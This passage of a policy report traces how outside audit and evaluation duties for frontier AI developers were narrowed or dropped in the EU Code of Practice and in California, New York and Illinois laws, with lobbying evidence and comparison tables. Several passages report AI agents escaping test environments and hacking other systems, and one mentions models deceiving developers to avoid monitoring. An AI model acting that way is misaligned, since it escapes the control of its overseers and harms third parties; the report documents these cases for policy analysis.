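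The second draft of the Code listed the main duties under the EU's whistleblowing directive, such as acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the third draft had cut these protections back. The final text still includes whistleblower protections, but in less detail. The loss is limited because Article 87 of the Act applies the directive to reports of violations, whether or not a company has signed the Code.

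### What the companies asked for

Germany's lobby register is more useful than the EU's here because it publishes the papers that companies send to ministries, with dates and recipients. According to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), Google sent the digital ministry a joint company paper on 25 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft appeared. The Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) shows that Microsoft sent the economy ministry a paper on the second draft on 10 February and another on the third draft on 8 April.

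The joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* called for outside assessment to be "only optional". The second draft required outside assessment if the model might add risk or if the developer lacked expertise. The companies also proposed rewording this requirement so that outside assessment would only be encouraged, and only if both conditions were met.

Suppose a developer with 50 safety researchers builds a model with a new ability to attack computer networks. The second draft would have required an outside assessment of that risk. The companies' version would have neither required nor encouraged one, because the developer has its own experts. Since the largest developers employ the most experts, the change would have exempted the companies with the most capable models.

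The joint paper called deep access for evaluators "a red line". The companies wanted to limit outsiders to an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a model and read its answers but not inspect its internal workings. The companies also wanted to decide whether results became public. They cited security and intellectual property. The security concern is serious because a model's weights are valuable to thieves, but developers can give evaluators supervised access without handing over a copy.

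Microsoft made a similar case. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, it objected to "non-restrictive" access and suggested bug bounties and outside research as alternatives. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it argued that the science of evaluation was too new to justify a mandate and asked the drafters to remove near misses from incident reporting.

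| Request | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the safety report due at release, not before | Developers, after the first draft | Granted, December 2024 |
| Remove the external auditor as an indicator | Joint paper | Granted, March 2025, when all indicators went |
| Remove discrimination from the mandatory risks | Joint paper | Granted, March 2025 |
| Remove harmful manipulation from the mandatory risks | Microsoft, after the third draft | Refused |
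| Make outside evaluation optional | Joint paper and Microsoft | Refused, with two exceptions |
| Limit outside evaluators to API access | Joint paper | Refused |

Companies won several changes to reporting and scope but failed to make external evaluation optional within the Code. This may be partly because they cared more about copyright. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

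### Why discrimination left the list

The list of mandatory risks determines what evaluators test for. The first draft of the code named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft merged automated research into loss of human oversight, which left five. The third moved discrimination to a list of other risks that developers need to consider only in certain cases. The final text kept the remaining four (ALLAI, *GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

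Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft asked for this change in identical words, and it concluded that "the tech giants got their way". The matching wording is good evidence of coordination, though the paper Google filed was openly a joint text. The paper also refers to an open question from the chairs about removing discrimination, so the drafters were considering the change before they read the companies' answer.

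In the joint paper, companies argued that discrimination was "especially difficult to measure" in the model itself because it depended heavily on how others built the model into products. Microsoft reused this argument almost word for word in April 2025 to ask the drafters to remove harmful manipulation from the list, and they refused. The argument alone cannot explain both results. The drafters may have found it more convincing for discrimination, or may have been unwilling to shorten the list again after the protests in March.

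Those protests did not bring discrimination back. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that recital 110 of the Act names discrimination as an example of systemic risk. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Campaign groups argued in 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that the Act requires developers to assess every systemic risk, even if companies that build on their models have duties of their own.

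### Access to the drafters

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on lobby papers and interviews with insiders. They found that the chairs held dedicated workshops for model developers, and that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. About 350 other organisations could not attend. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and could speak only if invited. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

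Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did in number, but a workshop where 30 companies can question the drafters probably offers more influence than a meeting of hundreds. The drafters also had practical reasons to hold the workshops, since they needed to know what developers could do and the Code would fail if no developer signed it. These reasons justify consulting developers closely, but not withholding the minutes from everyone else, which sources told the investigators had happened.

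The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and another belonged to Accenture, which works with several large developers. In June 2025 the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about these ties (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. A biased summary could have affected the text, but the investigators did not identify a clause that changed this way.

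The US government joined the lobbying near the end. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, as Euronews (2025) reported, and also pressed for a pause in applying the Act. The third draft was already public, so the letter could have affected only the last round. In June Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting ended. Pressure also came from European industry, with twelve digital associations calling the third draft an "encouraging - but still insufficient" step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

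### Could the Code go further than the Act?

The companies' main legal argument was that a code for applying the Act cannot add duties to it. Microsoft pointed out that the Act prescribes no particular method of evaluation and that recital 114 allows internal or external testing. In its comments on the second draft, the company had complained that the copyright section confused recitals with binding obligations. These positions are compatible, because a recital can help interpret an article without creating a duty, but they show that each side cited recitals when doing so helped its case.

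The drafters accepted part of the argument. They said the conditions in the second draft were "in line with our interpretation of Recital 114". The recital's words "as appropriate" leave room for a code to explain when outside testing is appropriate, and the final text does roughly that. A statement issued with the final safety chapter and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and calls the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

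Governments and companies kept mandatory outside testing out of the Act in 2023, and in 2025 companies cited its absence as a reason to keep it out of the Code. If the Act had required independent evaluators, the Code's drafters could have spent the winter discussing what qualifications and access those evaluators should have.

The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, but still wanted changes to its "very extensive but vaguely worded" testing duties.

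### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the outside evaluations, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Google signed the final text even though it names internal workings among the things that evaluators may need to see, which shows that the red line in the joint paper was negotiable. But the text only requires "adequate" access, so developers and the AI Office can still disagree about what that means for a particular model.

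In practice, companies that sign the Code have to meet its safety commitments, because the AI Office can judge them against those commitments. A company can still leave the Code or, like Meta, never sign it. It then has to satisfy Article 55, which lets it evaluate its models with its own staff. On the six-outcome scale, legislators and drafters together made external evaluation voluntary, then narrowed it for the companies that signed the Code.

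### The Commission's own evaluations

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate any developer's models, including Meta's. The Commission may do so if the developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The 2021 proposal contained nothing similar for general-purpose models, so this mechanism grew stronger during drafting.

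The Commission's evaluations avoid the main weakness of those in the Code, because the developer does not choose or pay the evaluator. But the Act sets no schedule for them. The Code's evaluations cover each new model unless an exception applies, while the Commission must first decide that a model is worth testing and find the staff to test it.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules, left that date unchanged. The Commission can now restrict a model's sale or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to give evaluators access to a model risks the same fine.

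On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could evaluate a model that is on sale but might have no power over the experiments in which the agents escaped.

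## California: SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024–2025

California legislators twice put a third-party audit requirement in a bill on frontier AI developers, and neither requirement became law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Legislators cut the requirement from the second, SB 53, before he signed it a year later. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote both bills.

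### SB 1047 before the veto

In its final form, SB 1047 covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The table compares the bill Wiener introduced in February 2024 with the version both chambers passed that August.

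| Mechanism | Introduced, February 2024 | Passed, August 2024 | Change before the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | None | Yearly, by an auditor the developer hires | Added |
| State oversight body | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | A Board of Frontier Models in the Government Operations Agency | Narrowed |
| Certification of compliance | Yearly, under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with civil penalties only | Narrowed |
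| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the Division | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Kept |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Required | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees may report to the authorities | Same | Kept |

Anthropic's influence on the August text is unusually easy to trace. In a letter to Wiener on 23 July 2024, the company asked him to drop the Frontier Model Division and let the state seek penalties only after a developer had caused harm. On 15 August the Assembly's Appropriations Committee removed the Division and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener said the amendments included some of Anthropic's requests. A week after the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose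 the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal.

A different set of critics, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, opposed the perjury clause, warning that developers could go to jail if others misused their products. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls this claim misleading. Wiener replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one, so opponents could no longer make the argument.

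The audit requirement was added to the bill in the Assembly and survived the August amendments. The new Board would have set auditing standards with the Government Operations Agency, and the attorney general could have requested unredacted copies of the developers' records. Opponents campaigned loudest against the bill's liability rules, which may have drawn attention away from the audit. The dispute over advertising may have had the same effect on the audit in the Digital Services Act.

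The veto ended all six mechanisms. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied to models because of their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not criticise the audit. He may have been persuaded by the argument about size and cost, by the companies or by both, and the message does not show which.

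Two years later, after AI systems had escaped from their developers' control, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

### How SB 53 gained an audit

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models. The group's June 2025 report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It supported many of the ideas in SB 1047, including independent evaluation, even though one of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill.

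Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing centre called CalCompute. The Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0. On 8 July 2025 Wiener added published safety protocols and incident reports, following the experts' recommendations.

Eight days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended the bill to require a yearly outside audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Auditors would have had access to any material they reasonably needed and would have sent their results to the attorney general. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee approved the bill despite renewed objections from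 the technology industry.

The next table compares the bill after that committee's amendments with the law Newsom signed on 29 September.

| Mechanism | July 2025 | Signed law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Yearly from 2030 | None | Dropped |
| Published safety plan | Developers with revenue above $100 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million, in less detail | Narrowed |
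| Assessments of risks from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Narrowed |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, including any theft of model weights | Within 15 days, but theft counts only if someone dies or is injured | Narrowed |
| Shutdown capability | Developers disclose whether they have it | No such duty | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Narrowed |
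| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation | Narrowed |

One late change made the law stricter. The July text defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Wiener at a hearing that 100 seemed like a lot, and the final law lowered the threshold to 50.

### Who removed the audit

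Legislators probably cut the audit requirement on 29 August, a week before the better-known amendments of 5 September. Transformer reported in early September that they had cut it "last week" and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. A California Legislature analysis (2025) confirms that the 2 September text already included the higher threshold. The 5 September amendments then weakened other parts of the bill, such as the reporting of stolen model weights.

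SB 53 left the Appropriations Committee on 29 August. Twice a year, this committee decides in private which bills go to a full vote, and SB 53 was one of about 260 that summer. There was no public debate on the removal.

The privacy committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns without identifying who had asked for each one. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, campaign groups, safety experts and academics. He added that Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a technology trade association. When the newspaper asked who was behind individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

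The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine opponents in September 2025, all business or industry associations, four of which would have accepted the bill with amendments. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for more. Their remaining complaints, as the committee quoted them, concerned fines, trade secrets and whistleblowers. The three groups also mentioned an earlier letter of 12 July, but the committee did not add the audit until 16 July, so they cannot have asked for its removal in that letter.

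In a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to create a register of AI auditors, the same three associations and TechCA, another trade group, had called the auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, rules of conduct and resources. The letter is good evidence that they wanted no audit mandate, but in it they did not ask for the one in SB 53 to be deleted.

OpenAI's known request came on 11 August, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed law contains a weaker version. It lets the state accept federal rules in place of its own incident-reporting rules, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

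Anthropic backed SB 53 after the audit requirement was removed. In its letter of support, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Nothing in the letter suggests that Anthropic had asked for the removal. In 2024, the company had argued that the law would eventually require some form of outside testing, though it wanted to develop the testing method first.

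Spending records do not help much, because organisations that employ lobbyists in California report their total quarterly payments and the bills they worked on, but not how much they spent on each bill. OpenAI hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party in the year to mid-August 2025, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer. By then, two new political funds opposed to AI regulation had also appeared, one from Meta and one backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The hiring and the funds show that the industry was increasing its political pressure just before the amendments, but not what it asked for.

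### Lobbying, the governor or cost?

Cost to the state is a weak explanation for removing the audit requirement. The Appropriations Committee reviews public spending, but developers would have paid the auditors themselves, and the first audits were more than four years away. Cost to the companies is a weak explanation too, because legislators also raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, which left only the largest developers.

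The shortage of auditors was a real problem, but the 2030 start date was meant to solve it. Legislators who still doubted that there would be enough auditors could have chosen a later date or let the state postpone the requirement. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, two years before the one California deleted would have started.

Newsom's influence is harder to judge. His office took part in the talks, and after the veto of SB 1047, Wiener had good reason to remove anything that might prompt another veto. But Newsom's own experts had recommended independent evaluation, so he could have defended the audit as their idea. Without a record of the talks, outsiders can't tell whether his office requested the audit's deletion or merely accepted it.

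Other bills suggest that the opposition was to audits in general. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) lists three other California bills from 2025 whose earlier versions included independent AI audits. Two were on companion chatbots and one was on healthcare, and all three lost their audits. A fourth bill, on automated decisions about matters such as jobs, still had its audit in July 2026 but had not passed. Because the bills covered different companies and risks, a problem specific to SB 53 cannot explain the whole pattern. Either or both of two other factors could explain it: the trade associations' objections to audits and the lack of auditing standards, which the committee considered the main obstacle.

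Most likely, trade associations opposed the audit and Wiener gave it up to get the bill enacted, and the risk of another veto strengthened the associations' position. It is unproven which organisation asked for the audit's removal and whether the governor's office supported the request.

The concessions made the bill easier to pass. The Assembly approved it 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan.

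### What the state can check now

Most of the requirements that survived were close to what companies already did. According to a California State Senate press release, SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The law makes these commitments binding, so a developer can no longer quietly abandon its safety plan.

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The law sets no minimum standard for the framework. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to use any.

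Suppose a developer's framework promises that before every release it will run five tests of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. Under pressure to launch, managers skip two and publish a summary saying the assessment found acceptable risk. Under the July text, an auditor could have asked for the results of all five. Under the signed law, the state can fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but only if someone discovers the breach.

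SB 53 legally protects employees who work on safety when they report concerns to the attorney general. It does not protect contractors who run safety tests, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

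Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request the unredacted text, but SB 53 gives no similar right. The state does receive confidential summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally. Although the developer writes these summaries, they are one of the law's more useful sources of information because they cover models the public may never see.

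Developers must report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow, and developers do not have to report the theft of a model's weights unless someone is hurt as a result. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that thieves with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

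The same limit applies when a developer loses control of a model. If an AI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's database, the developer would usually have to report it only if it caused death or injury. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. California's definition could therefore exclude many of the escapes that alarmed Newsom in 2026.

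SB 53's fines are lower than SB 1047's but easier to impose. SB 1047 allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train, but only after harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million for a missing report without showing that anyone was in danger.

### Carnegie's advice on implementation

The main study of how to apply the law is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer. It argues that SB 53 helps with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in bad rules while waiting can leave the public exposed. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, which can inform stricter rules later.

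The report says the approach also gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. That is generous to the signed law, since legislators removed the yearly check that would have provided most of the verification. The report acknowledges that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in the frameworks as an open question, and a vague framework would be hard to enforce.

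Several of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic. Michael Chen works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, joined OpenAI. Two other writers went to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. The report discloses these moves, which are not evidence that anyone softened its findings. But Cuéllar was partly assessing an approach he had helped to design, so the report's favourable view of "trust but verify" deserves more caution than its criticism of the gaps.

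### A register of auditors and a voluntary scheme

While legislators were deleting audit mandates, two companion bills were meant to develop the profession needed to carry out audits. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, from February 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors but did not require any company to be audited. Auditors would have to disclose their methods, avoid financial interests in their clients and wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited.

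At its first hearing the bill had no registered opponents. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, sent only a letter of concern about missing standards and resources. In reply, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) pointed to several auditing firms that had emerged after New York City required audits of hiring software in 2021. By July the Alliance, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the CCIA opposed the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025).

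The Chamber and its allies argued that auditors needed clear standards, proper credentials and consequences for misconduct. AB 1405 would have supplied some of these, including a public way to report misconduct, but it left the audit standards to "generally accepted industry best practices".

The 2025 version of the second bill, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models a presumption against liability if the models caused harm. By July 2026 the bill no longer included this presumption. The new version created a commission to write voluntary standards, with one tier for compliance with state law and another for developers that wanted to show they exceeded it. Auditors with enough expertise could become "independent verification organisations" and apply the higher standard. In a lawsuit, an audit would count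 as relevant evidence but would not decide the case.

TechNet opposed this version too, warning of conflicting state schemes, and the Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI. Both preferred established national or international standards bodies. Their position is coherent, but it weakens the claim that a lack of standards was the only obstacle, because they also resisted California's attempt to write standards.

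Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. The final AB 1405 requires the register to open by 1 January 2029, two years later than first planned, and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits after that date. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and the Business Software Alliance opposed them. Newsom has since ordered agencies to speed up their work on both, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

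The day after signing them, Newsom approved an audit mandate for companion chatbots, not frontier models. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits. In the version before legislators that July, the attorney general would set professional standards for the auditors, which answered the objection raised against every earlier audit bill.

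## New York and Illinois, 2025–2026

New York legislators dropped a yearly audit requirement from their frontier AI bill in spring 2025, and California legislators did the same a few months later. In 2026, Illinois legislators borrowed most of the text of the two resulting laws and added an audit requirement, which they kept.

### The RAISE Act from draft to law

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it, would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting when the law took effect. It would also have let the attorney general read the auditor's unredacted report.

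Both chambers passed a changed version on 12 June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to an online encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. She signed the follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

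The table compares the introduced version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the later print that both chambers passed and with the replacement, the Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Mechanism | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Replacement, March 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Yearly | None | None | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; fewer kinds of incident | Narrowed |
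| State access to the safety plan | Unredacted, on request | Redacted only where federal law requires it | The published version, with the developer's redactions | Narrowed |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Same | None | Dropped |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | None | None | Dropped |
| Registration | None | None | A disclosure statement every two years | Added |
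| Oversight office | None | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Added |
| Highest fine | 5% of the cost of computing power for training, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Narrowed |

The fines fell most. For a developer that had spent $2 billion on computing power to train its frontier models, the maximum for a first violation dropped from $100 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

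The 72-hour deadline survived, but the new law applies it to fewer incidents. Both 2025 versions covered the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own if the incident showed an increased risk of serious harm. The new law uses California's narrower definition, which leaves out thefts that injure nobody.

The replacement also removed a ban on releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban gave the state a safety standard to enforce that the developer had not written, though it was not a verification mechanism.

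The new office is the main gain. Developers pay for it, and it can write rules and ask for more information, such as details after an incident or a copy of each developer's safety framework. In the New York State Senate's statement *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes presented the office as a protection that California's law lacks. The office's extra powers concern reporting and publication, so they probably do not let it order an audit.

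### New York's law contains no audit

Published accounts disagree on whether New York requires audits and how often. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the act Hochul signed requires yearly audits. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the state passed an audit requirement and then removed it.

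The legislative texts contradict all three. Neither the version that both chambers passed in June 2025 nor its replacement has an audit clause. The official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists ten sections, none of them on audits. In May 2026 Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) to add a yearly outside check, which would have been unnecessary if the law already had one.

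The mistaken accounts probably rely on the bill as introduced. Under that version, the audit duty would begin 90 days after a developer "first qualifies", which a reader could take to mean a single audit. Other summaries mix up the versions too. Levi and colleagues correctly say that New York requires no audit, but they give its threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people, which comes from the repealed text, while the current threshold is more than 50.

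The law requires a developer to describe in its framework how it handles "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, but it sets no minimum. A developer that makes very little use of third parties can say so and still comply.

### Who wanted a weaker bill in New York

Legislators had removed the audit by the final version of the bill, which Open States dates to 9 June 2025, three days before the vote. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* still lists the audit in a summary that carries the number of the Assembly's 16 May version. If the summary describes that version, legislators cut the audit in the last few weeks before passage, as California's did.

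NYU Stern blames "heavy industry influence" for the removal of the audit. This is plausible, but the centre names no company and wrongly says the removal came after the bill passed, so its account is weak evidence of who caused it. The governor's December deal cannot explain the removal, because the audit had been removed six months earlier.

Hochul's condition does explain the lower fines and the narrower definition of an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Matching rules save developers work and are a reasonable aim. But by copying California's text, New York also adopted the concessions that companies had won there, whether or not anyone asked for them again.

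According to the encyclopedia article, Leading the Future, the political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, also planned to campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress. The fund became public only after the bill had passed, so its spending cannot have caused the audit's removal. The fund may have affected the later negotiations with the governor, and it warned legislators in other states that they could face similar campaigns if they sponsored such a bill.

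### How Illinois passed SB 315

SB 315 began as a placeholder bill titled "BUSINESS-TECH", which Senate President Don Harmon filed in January 2025, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. It lay idle for most of the next year. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment with the AI safety text, and three more amendments followed by 21 May. The Senate adopted all four that day and passed the bill 52 to 5. A House committee approved it 12 to 0 on 26 May, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 the next day without changing the Senate's text. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

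The House voted only 16 days after the first amendment, so opponents had little time to organise, but everyone else also had little time to find weaknesses in the text.

The law's registration requirement and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor take effect a year later. *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that legislators amended the bill to delay full implementation into 2028. If that is right, the delay was a concession, and the audit counts as both "delayed" and "kept".

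Illinois makes the framework and the audit compulsory on the same day, so the first auditors will have little record of compliance to examine, though most large developers will already have frameworks they wrote for California. The Illinois law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### The audit, feature by feature

The table uses the Senate's text, which the Illinois General Assembly published and the House left unchanged.

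| Feature | What the law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | A third party with proven competence, including experience of working with experts in frontier model safety | No state licence or register |
| Who appoints and pays | The developer; the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No limit on how many years one auditor may stay |
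| Access | Everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents | The developer may restrict copying and note-taking, and require the auditor to work on its premises |
| Standard | Whether the developer "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks and transparency | No agency has the task of writing audit standards |
| Frequency | Every year | No extra audit after a major change |
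| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it | State officials have no right to the unredacted report |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | A critical report brings no automatic fine |

New York's original bill would have given the attorney general the full audit report on request. Surprisingly, Illinois gives its attorney general and its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security only the version that the developer has redacted. The Illinois law exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" these offices from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit. But officials who see only the redacted version may not know they have reason to sue.

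The limits on copying have a good security reason, since an auditor's laptop holding a developer's secrets would be a target for theft. But they could also make a critical finding harder to defend, because an auditor who says a safety test never took place needs to be able to point to the evidence months later, when it is still in the developer's building.

The auditor independence rules are less extensive than those in the Digital Services Act, which restricts related consulting and limits how long a company may keep the same auditor. Illinois bans a "financial interest" without defining it, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count.

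All three states let developers meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* points out that only Illinois requires the federal rule to include audits at least as strict as its own. A federal agency therefore could not replace the Illinois audit with a simple reporting form, though Congress could still override the state law.

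### Following a safety plan and having a safe model

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor verifies that a developer follows its own safety framework and meets its transparency duties, but the law doesn't require anyone to verify that the model is safe.

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework to give every new model 40 hacking tasks and to delay release if the model solves more than 20. A model solves 18, and the company releases it. The auditor reads the logs, confirms that staff ran all 40 tasks and counted correctly, and reports that the company complied. An outside evaluator who tests the same model with harder tasks and better tools might find that it can break into a hospital's network. The audit report would still be accurate, because the company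 did what it had promised.

The developer also decides what to promise. It can raise the limit from 20 tasks to 30 if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, and the next auditor will apply the new limit. The public at least learns that the limit has changed, which would be hard to discover if the developer had ignored the old one.

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the bill, made the same point to Dougherty. He said a company can do everything in its framework "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". As the next step, Wisor wants outsiders to evaluate the models themselves, including when they are ready for release.

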